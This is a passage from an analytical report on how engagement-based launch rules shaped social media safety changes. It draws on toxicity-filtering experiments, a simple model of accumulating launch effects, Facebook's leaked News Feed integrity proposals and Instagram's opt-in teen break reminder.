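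In this example, the team could see the benefit by counting abusive messages per sender. That count would miss harms that only the recipient experiences, such as distress or a decision to leave the network. Harms to people who don't use the product are even harder to measure. If a user reads hateful posts and then attacks a stranger, the victim may not have an account, in which case no metric for either group includes them.

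The browser experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found signs of interference. The extension left participants' own writing alone, but when participants saw less toxicity, their posts and comments were also 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. Many readers of those posts were presumably outside the experiment, so a company that compared only the participants would miss any benefit to those readers.

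Stray and colleagues make a related point about their own experiment, which changed what individual users saw on three platforms and so can't be used to estimate what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. They reasonably expect the benefits of a platform-wide change to be larger, because less polarised users share less polarising material and because creators would adapt to a ranking that rewarded constructive posts.

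A simulation gives some indirect support for studying the network as a whole. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching to the chronological feed had no significant effect on individual users' hostility to the other party. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled the same switch across a whole network and found that it consistently made the debate less segregated. Segregation is a property of the network, so a survey of individual users can't measure it. But segregation and hostility are different outcomes, and the simulated result depends on the model.

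Other spillovers reduce the benefit. Participants whose extension hid toxic posts spent 1.8 more minutes a day (22%) on other social and messaging sites where it hid nothing, so some of the harm may have moved there. A test that measures only the company's own product would count this as lost use and would not record what people saw on the other sites.

### How small effects accumulate

The problems so far concern a single test. Over many tests, a launch rule also affects which ordinary features reach users, and a simple model shows how this could change a product's safety.

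Let *E* be a change's effect on engagement and *S* its effect on safety, with positive values of *S* meaning less harm. Suppose that, across all the changes a company tests, *E* and *S* are jointly normal with a mean of zero and a correlation of ρ (rho). Let σ now be the SD of the safety effects across changes, and σ_E the SD of the engagement effects. If the company launches every change with a positive *E*, the average engagement effect of a launched change is √(2/π) × σ_E, or about 0.8σ_E. For a given *E*, the expected safety effect is ρσ × *E*/σ_E. Combining the two gives:

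expected safety effect per launch ≈ 0.8ρσ

As an illustration, if ρ is −0.3, each launch lowers safety by 0.24σ on average, so 100 launches lower it by about 24σ. If ρ is +0.3, the same 100 launches would raise safety by about 24σ. If ρ is zero, selecting for engagement has no expected effect on safety.

The size of the loss depends on σ. If a typical change moves harm by 0.1%, so that σ is 0.1%, a loss of 24σ means about 2.4% more harm. A net loss also becomes more likely as launches accumulate. With ρ at −0.3, the total effect on safety has about a 78% chance of being negative after ten launches and about a 99% chance after 100.

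A product can become less safe even when no one rejects a safety change. This can happen entirely through ordinary features that raise engagement, if each one also increases harm by too little for its own A/B test to detect.

The result also depends on three simplifying assumptions: effects add up, the average proposal is neutral for safety, and the company knows each change's true effect on engagement. If the average proposal improved safety by more than 0.24σ, safety would improve overall despite a ρ of −0.3. If half the variance in the measured effects is noise, the safety loss over 100 launches falls from 24σ to about 17σ, because the rule selects less accurately for engagement.

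If the company adopts a stricter rule and launches only the top 12% of changes by engagement, the expected loss per launch doubles to about 0.5σ. But the total loss across 200 tested changes falls from about 24σ to about 12σ, because 24 changes launch instead of 100.

### Experiments that measured both harm and use

Outsiders rarely see a company's own tests, such as those Facebook ran on its News Feed, so much of the public evidence on the sign of ρ comes from experiments using browser extensions and research partnerships. These experiments show whether particular changes that reduced harm raised or lowered use. They don't measure ρ directly, because ρ describes all the changes a company tests, many of which have little to do with safety.

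In a field experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a desktop browser extension. After two weeks of normal use, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 of them. It hid any text with a toxicity score above 0.3, the level at which about three in ten human raters would call the text toxic. Over six weeks, it removed about 7% of what the platforms served. The text these users saw was on average 73% less toxic than what the control group saw.

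The treated users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (down 9.2%) and 0.6 fewer on YouTube (down 6.8%). The estimate for Twitter was also negative but far from significant. Ad impressions fell by 27% on Facebook and about 6% on Twitter. The researchers counted ads that the extension had hidden as if users had seen them, so the hiding itself didn't cause the drop. Engagement fell more among people who had seen more toxic material before the experiment.

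This is direct evidence of a trade-off, but the estimates are uncertain. When the researchers accounted for similarity between each person's days, the overall fall in engagement was significant only at the 10% level. The extension's threshold was also below the 0.7 that the makers of these toxicity classifiers suggest for research on harassment, so it hid many posts that an integrity team might leave alone. And the platforms' ranking systems received no signal that posts were missing, whereas a company that made the same change itself could choose better replacements.

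Changes that replace a whole ranking system can reduce engagement far more. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) studied 8 million users of a TikTok-like app in India, 2 million of whom received randomly chosen posts instead of a personalised feed. They saw 27% fewer toxic posts in a month but spent 35% less time on the app. The random feed also removed much of the harmless material that people liked, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much removing toxic posts alone would reduce use. Users who had previously seen the least toxic content saw more of it under the random feed, going from 10 toxic posts a month to 13. Similarly, Gauthier and colleagues found that moving X users from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one increased engagement.

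A more targeted change seems to reduce engagement less. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 727 participants in which an extension on X pushed down posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. A week of this re-ranking cut exposure to such posts by 91% and made participants feel about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. The 2024 preprint reported no significant change in sessions, time spent, likes or reposts.

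The published version found a small drop in overall activity. Participants with the cleaner feed spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to the technology news site The Decoder. ScienceBlog reports that they also saw fewer posts but engaged at slightly higher rates with those they saw. The change would therefore be a loss under a launch rule based on time spent, but might be a gain under one based on likes per post viewed.

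Other experiments found no loss, or even a gain. Stray and colleagues ran the largest of the extension experiments, following 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Participants kept their normal feeds or received one of five alternatives. Two of these moved constructive posts up, and one of those two also moved toxic posts down. Of the other three, one added news, one replaced political posts with ones that might appeal to both parties, and one showed posts that challenged political stereotypes.

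On average, the five alternatives slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by 0.027 SD. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The rise on X suggests that departing from a platform's own ranking doesn't always reduce use, and that the same changes could pass an engagement test at one company and fail at another.

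Only 3,739 of the experiment's participants completed the final survey, although dropout was similar across the groups. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. The feed that moved toxic posts down had no significant effect on reported experience, and it reduced hostility by more than the average.

Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a study on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. The study found that people could enjoy a less toxic feed at least as much as a more toxic one. Researchers assigned 2,000 active users, all US citizens who identified as Democrats or Republicans, to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, one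 was chronological, and one made toxic posts and very frequent posters less prominent. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

People who received the feed with fewer toxic posts saw less toxicity than those with the engagement feed, and after the election they also reported enjoying Bluesky more. The engagement feed showed more outrage but didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. Enjoyment was measured by survey, however, so a launch rule based on sessions wouldn't count it. Bluesky's users lean left and may respond differently from users of larger networks.

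The Nextdoor trials are the closest to a normal A/B test, because the company built the filters and ran them on its own service. In the first trial, from 2022, the filter hid comments that members had already reported. Most people had seen them by then, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither filter significantly changed visits or how much people read or wrote.

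Grüning and Katsaros conclude that filtering may be a low-risk way to reduce the visibility of offensive content. The averages and test statistics they report imply a 95% interval for the change in sessions of about −1.5% to +0.4% in the first trial and −2.6% to +1.1% in the second. These intervals rule out losses as large as those in the toxicity experiment on Facebook, but not a loss of 0.5%, so both filters would have failed a guardrail with the margin from the break-reminder example.

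Much of the difference between the experiments' results may come from how much content each change removed. In the second Nextdoor trial, only about 1 in 1,700 of the posts that control users viewed was offensive by the filter's standard. The extension that hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube removed about 1 item in 15. A filter that removes as little as Nextdoor's can hardly reduce engagement much, even if every offensive post is unusually engaging. For narrow filters, the link between safety and engagement is therefore probably close to zero. It is more likely to be negative for changes that remove a larger share of what people read, at least on Facebook, where use fell in both extension experiments that included it. On X, the direction is uncertain. In the simulation of a switch to a chronological feed there, engagement fell on average but rose in about a third of the months,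 so whether the change passes might depend on the month in which a company tests it.

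## What happened to Facebook's News Feed safety proposals

Between 2017 and 2020, Facebook's integrity teams proposed many changes to how the News Feed ranked posts. Much of what outsiders know about these proposals comes from reporters' interviews with staff and from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager on one of the teams, copied before she left in 2021. Some of the documents record test results and why the company launched, weakened or rejected the change. Lost engagement counted against several safety changes. In other cases, staff said executives feared accusations of political bias, or the company said the idea was unfair or not effective enough.

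### Sparing Sharing

Facebook's ranking system learned from likes, shares and comments, so a person who reacted to 1,500 posts had more influence over it than a person who reacted to 15. The most active accounts were also more partisan than average. Some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested that they were bots or were run by people working in shifts. In 2017 the News Feed integrity team, under Carlos Gomez Uribe, proposed reducing the spread of posts that these accounts disproportionately favoured. The team called the idea "Sparing Sharing", according to *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020). It would have most affected posts popular with the far right and far left.

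*A Gumshoe Reporter's Revealing Behind-the-Scenes Look at Facebook* (Barrett, 2024) reviews Horwitz's later book about Facebook. According to the book, the change "produced integrity gains almost across the board" because hyperactive users shared more misinformation, hate speech and clickbait than other users. Neither the article nor the review reports how the change affected sessions or any other engagement metric.

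Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, opposed the proposal. People who heard the discussion said he asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop whose members shared a lot of posts to sell cookies. He later didn't remember that example but did remember worrying about publishers that happened to have enthusiastic followings. Staff had also found more far-right than far-left publishers and accounts in the US, so the change would have affected conservatives more.

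The dispute went to Mark Zuckerberg in late 2017. He listened to both sides for about ten minutes, then told the team to launch the change but cut its weighting by 80%. A post that would have lost 50 points under the original version would now lose 10. Horwitz concludes in his book that this was too little to change the platform meaningfully. Uribe left within the year and blamed executives' narrow focus on American politics. He said that in other countries the change would have affected conservatives less than their opponents.

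Facebook's head of integrity replied to the article the next day in *Investments to Fight Polarization* (Rosen, 2020). Rosen wrote that the article used "a couple of isolated initiatives we decided against" to suggest that the company didn't care. He listed changes Facebook had made, including demoting clickbait and links to misleading posts, and said that some steps against polarising content had cost revenue.

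Sparing Sharing is weak evidence that engagement metrics block safety work, though people often cite it for that claim. The recorded argument was about fairness to publishers and the effect on conservatives. Limiting the most active users might well have reduced engagement, but nobody has published a test result showing that it did, or an account in which Zuckerberg gave lower engagement as the reason.

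### The points system for social interactions

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family over passive viewing of videos and news. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz report a second motive, found in internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

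Facebook measured its progress with points. A like earned one point. A reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multipliers, ten significant comments were worth as much as 300 likes, even if the commenters were insulting each other. (Barrett's review gives 15 points for a comment. Facebook changed the weights several times, which may explain the difference.)

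In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly rose. In repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Integrity researchers later found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the new system rewarded. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%.

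Facebook defended the change in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo that Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, sent to staff in 2021. Clegg wrote that research on well-being had largely motivated the change and that Facebook had refined the metric over time. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people find ways to exploit any such system and that the integrity team existed to limit the damage.

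So Facebook was willing to accept a drop in time spent for a change it described as good for users, at least when it expected other measures of use to improve. Two years later, executives were asking whether safety changes would lower MSI.

### Removing the downstream boost

A post's score in the feed depended partly on what the viewer would do with it and partly on what other people would do if the viewer passed it on. The second part was "downstream MSI". An employee's note, which forms part of Facebook's *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a set of leaked posts from December 2020, writes the score in simplified form:

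*V* = γ₁ × upstream + γ₂ × downstream

The upstream term predicts the viewer's own engagement, and the downstream term predicts engagement further along the chain of reshares. The two gammas are the weights on these terms. Suppose a holiday photo scores 10 upstream and 1 downstream, while a political rumour scores 8 and 6. With both weights at 1, the rumour ranks higher, with 14 points to the photo's 11. If Facebook sets the downstream weight to zero, the photo ranks higher, with 10 points to the rumour's 8.

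Integrity staff proposed removing the downstream boost, first for civic and health content. In early tests, this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook launched the change for those categories in spring 2020. Hagey and Horwitz don't say how the change affected engagement.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, then presented Zuckerberg with a proposal to extend the change to other content. In an April 2020 memo about the meeting, she wrote that Zuckerberg didn't think Facebook could "go broad" but was open to testing the idea. She also wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive, told CBS News that the memo was a "perfect, straightforward example" of growth being at odds with safety.

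This is the clearest example among the News Feed cases of an executive applying a metric standard. MSI worked as a guardrail metric, and "material" replaced a non-inferiority margin, although the memo gives no threshold for a material loss. But the words are Stepanov's summary, not Zuckerberg's own, and they set a condition for a future launch rather than report a failed test.

Facebook later reduced the role of predicted comments and shares for some content. In August 2021 it said it was expanding tests of this change for political posts. Backstrom explained that the company had come to think the drawbacks of engagement-based metrics outweighed their benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. In an April 2023 update, Facebook's *Political Content in Feeds* (2021) said the company was still moving political content away from engagement ranking and towards survey answers about what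 users found informative or worth their time. But by then Meta had softened its plan to demote political content, after finding that users liked the more extreme versions of the plan less, according to The Washington Times (2023).

In the note on scores, a departing employee who was otherwise sympathetic to integrity work argued that removing the boost was an inefficient way to reduce harm. Suppose the company wants to maximise engagement minus β times prevalence, where prevalence is how often people see harmful posts and β is how much the company cares about that. A demotion based on a classifier mostly affects posts that are likely to be harmful, while a penalty on the downstream term affects every post that people are likely to pass on, including charity appeals and jokes. For the same loss of engagement, the penalty would therefore leave more harmful posts in the feed.

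If the employee was right, Facebook could have had a good reason not to extend the change even if it cared a great deal about safety. But the argument depends on Facebook having classifiers that could find the harmful posts, and in many countries it didn't have them.

### The Big Levers experiment

*Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook post announcing a test, explains why the team working on violence in what the company called at-risk countries wanted tools that ignored a post's content and slowed anything that spread fast. Fact-checkers and classifiers covered these countries poorly, and the team thought such tools were easier to defend because nobody at Facebook would have to judge individual posts. The team intended the tools for crises.

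The experiment compared three changes. The first slowed posts that were moving quickly down a chain of reshares. The second demoted posts that had been through two or more reshares. The third removed the downstream boost for all content, as an earlier launch had already done for civic and health posts.

The test covered 4% of users in most of the highest-priority at-risk countries, excluding the United States, for one month. Three per cent of users received one of the changes and 1% served as the control group. The team planned to measure inflammatory content, misinformation and "essential content" along with MSI and sessions. This would have let readers of the results compare the reduction in harm with the loss of engagement.

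If Facebook tested the three changes on equal shares of users, each group had 1% of users. In a country with 64 million users, that is 640,000 people, enough to detect the 0.5% change in sessions from the earlier example. The test was probably worse at measuring the reduction in harmful posts. If Facebook assigned individual viewers to the groups, slowing reshares for 1% of them would hardly shorten reshare chains, because everyone else could still extend them. A full launch could then reduce harmful posts by much more than the test measured.

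The post announces the experiment and gives no results. In the comments, a colleague asked whether the link between long reshare chains and misinformation held outside the United States. Another employee answered that Facebook had already launched the demotion of long chains in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found that it reduced inflammatory content.

A data scientist had proposed a similar demotion in April 2019, for reshared posts when the viewer didn't know or follow the original author. The team estimated that it could significantly reduce misinformation. Haugen said that Facebook didn't adopt it because it would have reduced the amount of content on the platform, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*. A spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that the company did use this demotion, but only rarely, because it also affected harmless posts.

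### The angry reaction

From 2017, Facebook's ranking counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. Employees proposed counting several reactions, including the angry one, as no more than a like, or as nothing. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that a worldwide version of the plan was stopped at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". The recorded objection was therefore to ranking emotions in principle, and nobody seems to have cited a fall in engagement.

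In 2020, Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to one and a half likes. That September it set the weight of the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. According to one internal document, users were as active as before.

Facebook's decision to ignore angry reactions when ranking posts is a counterexample to the idea that safety changes always reduce engagement. But it was an unusually easy case because angry reactions were rare. People clicked the angry face 429 million times a week, less than 1% of the 63 billion weekly likes, so ignoring it was unlikely to change most people's feeds very much. Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever, asked about the emoji, said the company kept working to reduce content that creates negative experiences, including posts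 with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

### P(Bad for the World)

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that reached many people. A team trained a model to predict that answer and used it to demote posts in experiments called "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability.

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes two versions of a change to demote objectionable posts in the News Feed. The team reported that the results of the first version "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", meaning people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable material in the feed but didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

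Roose and colleagues don't name the person who approved the second version, and possibly nobody formally rejected the first. According to the summary, the drop in sessions "motivated us to try a different approach", so the team may have changed the design on its own because it knew what would pass. This is strong evidence that an engagement metric affected a safety change, because the explanation comes from the team's own record of the test.

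It is less clear how much safety the company gave up, because the article doesn't give the size of either effect. "Did not reduce sessions" may mean only that the test found no significant drop, and a weak demotion would probably have a smaller effect that was harder to detect. The survey measured users' opinions of posts, which are a useful signal but don't show that a post harmed anyone.

Osborne responded that Facebook never makes a News Feed change only because of its effect on time spent, and that the people who spoke to the reporters had no decision-making authority. Neither point contradicts the team's summary. The metric in question was sessions, and a drop in sessions can decide the outcome even when people also consider other factors.

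### Correct the record, hate bait and political objections

Roose and colleagues also describe two proposals for which the reported objection was not about engagement. One, "Correct the record," would have told people when they had interacted with false news and sent them to a fact-check. Facebook already did this for people who had shared misinformation about Covid-19, and employees wanted to extend it to other subjects. Two people familiar with the discussions said policy executives vetoed the extension because they feared most notifications would go to people who had shared stories from right-wing sites.

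The team called posts "hate bait" if they didn't quite break the rules on hate speech but attracted a flood of hateful comments. Employees built an algorithm to find and demote these posts. Facebook used it in groups but not on pages, which publishers and public figures run. Two people said this was because the policy team had found that it would mainly affect right-wing publishers.

Rosen denied that political concerns or reduced use had caused Facebook to shelve either project. Rosen said "Correct the record" hadn't worked as well as hoped, and the company had chosen other ways to fight misinformation. Rosen also said that using the hate-bait detector on pages might punish publishers for their followers' comments, or let opponents sabotage a page by flooding it with abuse.

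The sabotage problem is serious, and an honest reviewer could have raised it without caring which publishers would lose traffic. The claim about effectiveness is harder to assess because Facebook hasn't published a test of "correct the record". A result from the Covid-19 version would have been especially helpful.

Internal documents support the wider claim that politics influenced launches. In *Political Influences on Content Policy*, the departing employee wrote that the public policy team usually reviewed significant ranking changes and often vetoed those that hurt politically sensitive people or publishers. The employee quoted a July 2020 review that blocked changes to group recommendations. The reviewers expected affected publishers to accuse Facebook of bias during the election.

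Another post, from August 2019, describes a plan to favour news sources that users had rated as trustworthy. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, reports that Facebook dropped it to avoid accusations of "perceived anti-conservative bias". The company had previously denied withholding News Feed changes because of their effect on any one party, and it declined to explain the discrepancy. Osborne, discussing the public policy team's role, told Bloomberg that the people who set the platform's rules also consulted staff responsible for safety, human rights and civil rights.

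### Barriers to launch

Integrity staff had to satisfy more people than the owner of a metric. According to Horwitz and Seetharaman, every significant integrity change to ranking needed approval from engineering managers and from the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments, in a review nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies". The documents Bloomberg read describe "high barriers to launch" and a requirement to explain any effect on growth. Several employees told Roose and colleagues that they often had to show that a fix wouldn't anger powerful partisans or slow Facebook's growth.

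Some proposals probably never got that far. In 2018 a team called Common Ground, which worked on polarisation, described some of its ideas as "antigrowth" and warned that they might lower engagement. Haugen told reporters that data scientists could be discouraged from pursuing improvements that would take longer than three to six months to show results, and said that such a proposal "gets dropped on the floor".

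Growth teams didn't face an equivalent check on harm until late 2019, when Facebook introduced its first working hate-speech guardrails for growth experiments, Horwitz told Hendrix (2023) in *Broken Code*. Staff then discovered that six months of growth launches had been undoing the integrity team's work on ranking. The earlier model of accumulating small effects predicts this result when changes that raise engagement also tend to raise harm. Horwitz gave no figures in the interview, so the size of the effect is unknown.

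The employee who criticised the removal of the downstream boost described how this could happen unintentionally. The ranking formula might penalise a kind of clickbait, but the employee believed that A/B tests still counted all the engagement from those posts. An engineer could then add a new ranking signal that happened to correlate with the clickbait. This would bring the posts back, and the change would pass its A/B test because measured engagement had risen.

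The ranking system also made some demotions ineffective. According to an October 2019 document, even a 90% demotion did little against posts that the algorithms had boosted hundreds of times. If the system multiplies a post's score by 300 and a demotion then cuts it by 90%, the post still has 30 times its original score. Merrill and Oremus report that most posts scored a few hundred points but a few reached a billion, so halving those scores left the posts at the top of the feed. A test of such a demotion would show little benefit, so a reviewer might reasonably call it ineffective, even though the same classifier could have worked well if scores had been capped.

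### Engagement, politics and effectiveness

The cases differ in which objections people reported and in who reported them.

| Proposal | Engagement cost | Fear of political bias | Doubts about fairness or effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing Sharing | No figure published | Reported by staff | Kaplan: unfair to publishers with keen followings |
| Removing the downstream boost for all content | Condition for launch in Stepanov's memo | None reported | Departing employee: inefficient |
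| Demoting long reshare chains | Haugen: would have reduced the amount of content | None reported | Osborne: also affects harmless posts |
| Discounting angry reactions | No fall in activity after launch | None reported | Staff: caution about ranking emotions |
| P(Bad for the World), strong version | Fewer sessions in the test | None reported | None reported |
| Correct the record | Denied by Rosen | Reported by two people, denied by Rosen | Rosen: less effective than hoped |
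| Hate bait on pages | Denied by Rosen | Reported by two people, denied by Rosen | Rosen: unfair and open to sabotage |

Only two rows have an internal document that names an engagement metric as a reason for limiting the change: the downstream boost and the strong version of P(Bad for the World). Haugen gave a similar reason in the case of the reshare demotion, but hers is one former employee's account, and Facebook gave a different reason.

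In a similar test, a Facebook researcher turned off autoplay videos in the feed to encourage people to post more about their own lives. According to Cameron and colleagues' summary, the researcher thought the change might be good for well-being but would be hard to launch widely, because it immediately lowered MSI and shortened sessions. The change wasn't mainly a safety proposal, but the researcher predicted its rejection from the metrics alone.

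Facebook can also have more than one reason to reject a proposal. A publisher with an enthusiastic following brings Facebook engagement and may have allies in Congress, so demoting it could worry both the growth team and the policy team. An executive might then mention only the more respectable objection. Better metrics would help a proposal that failed because nobody had measured its benefits, but they would do little for "correct the record" if the policy team really vetoed it to avoid a political fight.

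### What the leaked documents leave out

Haugen's collection contains more than 1,300 documents (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*), and the public can read only some of them. Facebook said that "a curated selection out of millions of documents" couldn't support fair conclusions about the company (Ortutay, 2021, *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users*). Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, denied that the company put engagement before safety. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg accused the newspaper of quoting selectively and argued that the costs of some proposals outweigh their benefits.

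The complaint that the public record is selective is partly fair, because employees write long posts about their rejected proposals and an uneventful launch is less likely to become a news story. If Facebook rejected 10% of its safety proposals, and a rejected one was ten times as likely as a launched one to reach the press, rejected proposals would make up about 53% of the cases the public heard about. The leaked documents do include launches, however. At least three of the published titles begin with "[LAUNCH]", including the one for the civic and health change.

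Other biases make the problem look smaller than it was. Proposals that staff dropped before testing leave few documents, as do designs that a team weakened because it expected sessions to fall. Haugen also worked mainly on civic issues, so the collection may cover other kinds of harm less completely.

Selection affects how common such cases seem, but not whether a particular one happened. Stepanov's memo and the P(Bad for the World) summary show that Facebook sometimes limited safety changes because of their effect on engagement. Nobody outside the company has a full record of the safety changes Facebook tested, how many it launched and how each affected sessions or MSI. Rosen's list of successful changes doesn't include test results, so it can't show how much engagement Facebook was willing to lose.

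## What happened to protections for teenagers

Lawsuits over teenagers' mental health have made public some of the test results and forecasts that the News Feed cases lack. Much of the detail comes from *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief in which six US school districts quote internal documents and depositions from Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google. The districts are arguing their own side, and many of TikTok's and Snap's figures are redacted. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that Meta opposed releasing the documents behind the brief and called the quotations cherry-picked. In August 2026, current and former Meta staff gave more evidence in Oakland, California, at the trial of a lawsuit by four states.

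### Instagram's break reminder

In December 2021 Instagram launched Take a Break, which suggests that people pause after scrolling for a set time. Users had to switch it on. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team from April 2022 to February 2023, measured how many teenagers did so. He testified that about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users took up the app's features meant to curb excessive use (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). Fewer than 0.165% of teenagers both turned the reminder on and took the break.

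Other figures are higher. The school districts give an adoption rate of 0.45%, and NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) mentions an internal document that put use among teenagers at 1.8% at one point. The figures may refer to different dates or define use differently. Meta cut its own adoption target for the first half of 2022 from 0.6% of teenagers to 0.25%, according to an expert report for the plaintiffs cited in Novaknown's *Instagram’s Teen ‘Break’ Was Mostly a Reminder Nobody Turned On* (2026).

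When the feature launched, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that more than 90% of the teenagers who turned it on in early tests had kept it on. That figure leaves out teenagers who never turned it on, so overall use could still be very low. If 0.2% of teenagers turn a reminder on and 90% of them keep it, only 0.18% of all teenagers end up with it. Mosseri agreed in court that Meta had never disclosed the low take-up.

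Volichenko's team argued that Instagram should turn the reminder on automatically for younger teenagers, but didn't get approval. He testified that "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*). The core metrics were how long and how often people used Meta's products.

The team could not even test the default on new teenage users because managers considered it a "one-way door", according to an internal document quoted in the school districts' brief. They meant that Meta could hardly withdraw the default after launch, because doing so would look bad. According to another document, the team was to disregard any version of the reminder that caused a material loss of growth, engagement or revenue.

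This proposal was dropped before any test, so the loss counted against it was a forecast. Volichenko told the jury that there was a lot of fear that a default would cause large declines in the core metrics. Several levels of management would then have had to explain the decline to their superiors. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that performance reviews and pay for staff on user-facing products depended mostly on user numbers and time spent (Ortutay, 2026, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*).

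This account suggests how a metric can stop a proposal before anyone tests it. When an ordinary feature does badly in a test, the team can end the test and lose little. Testing a default break reminder carried two further risks for managers. They might have to answer for the drop in use, and if the test also showed a benefit to teenagers, Meta would have a record of that benefit when it decided whether to switch the reminder off again. A manager could avoid both risks by not running the test. Nobody had to answer for harm that continued because the reminder was off.

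Volichenko isn't a neutral witness. He left Meta because he felt the company didn't share his values, and he said he had been told that his team existed mainly to protect the company in lawsuits. But he gave his account under oath, and the document about the one-way door supports it. He also said that, more broadly, Meta often sidelined safety features that threatened usage metrics, according to the Daily Journal's *Ex-Meta scientist says wellbeing team partly aimed to shield company from lawsuits* (2026).

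Mosseri denied that Instagram had stalled. According to The Jerusalem Post, he testified that "most teens didn't want it" and that the company had gone ahead anyway. Instagram made the reminder a default for teenagers in September 2024, which in his view made the early figures irrelevant. The states' lawyer pointed out that the states had already sued by then.

### Opt-in settings and defaults

Few people change any setting, so low take-up is poor evidence that teenagers didn't want a feature. Meta's researchers had learned that its tools were hard to find and that most people kept the default settings. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, testified that the company knew fewer people would use the Take a Break reminder if it was not on by default. Béjar compared the reminder to an airbag that drivers have to turn on every time they get into a car.

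Other optional protections did about as badly. Apart from the first row, which comes from Volichenko's testimony, these figures are from the school districts' brief:

| Optional setting | Group | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram's features against excessive use | Weekly teenage users | About 0.2% |
| Instagram's limits on comments and messages from strangers | Young users | 0.08% |
| Instagram's Quiet Mode, which silences notifications | All users | 0.26% |
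| Instagram's hidden like counts, after launch | All users | 0.72% |
| Instagram's hidden like counts, January 2023 to March 2025 | Young users | 3.48% |
| Snapchat's Family Center, which shows parents a child's contacts | Teenage users | 0.33% |

Instagram has automatically applied a package of restrictions called Teen Accounts to teenagers since 2024. According to Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, 97% of US teenagers aged 13 to 15 have kept the restrictions, but they need a parent's permission to loosen them. The 97%, like the 0.2%, therefore doesn't show what teenagers want. To find out, a company could randomly switch a feature on for some teenagers and off for others, and let both groups change it freely. If teenagers had strong preferences, the two groups would end up with similar settings.

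An opt-in feature with so few users can hardly move any metric. Suppose a break reminder reduces time on the app by 5% for each teenager who has it. If 0.2% of teenagers turn it on, average time falls by only 0.01%. If it is on by default and 90% keep it, average time falls by 4.5%. With a standard deviation equal to the mean, as in the earlier sessions example, a test would need about 8,000 teenagers per group to detect the effect of the default version and 1.6 billion per group to detect the effect of the opt-in version.

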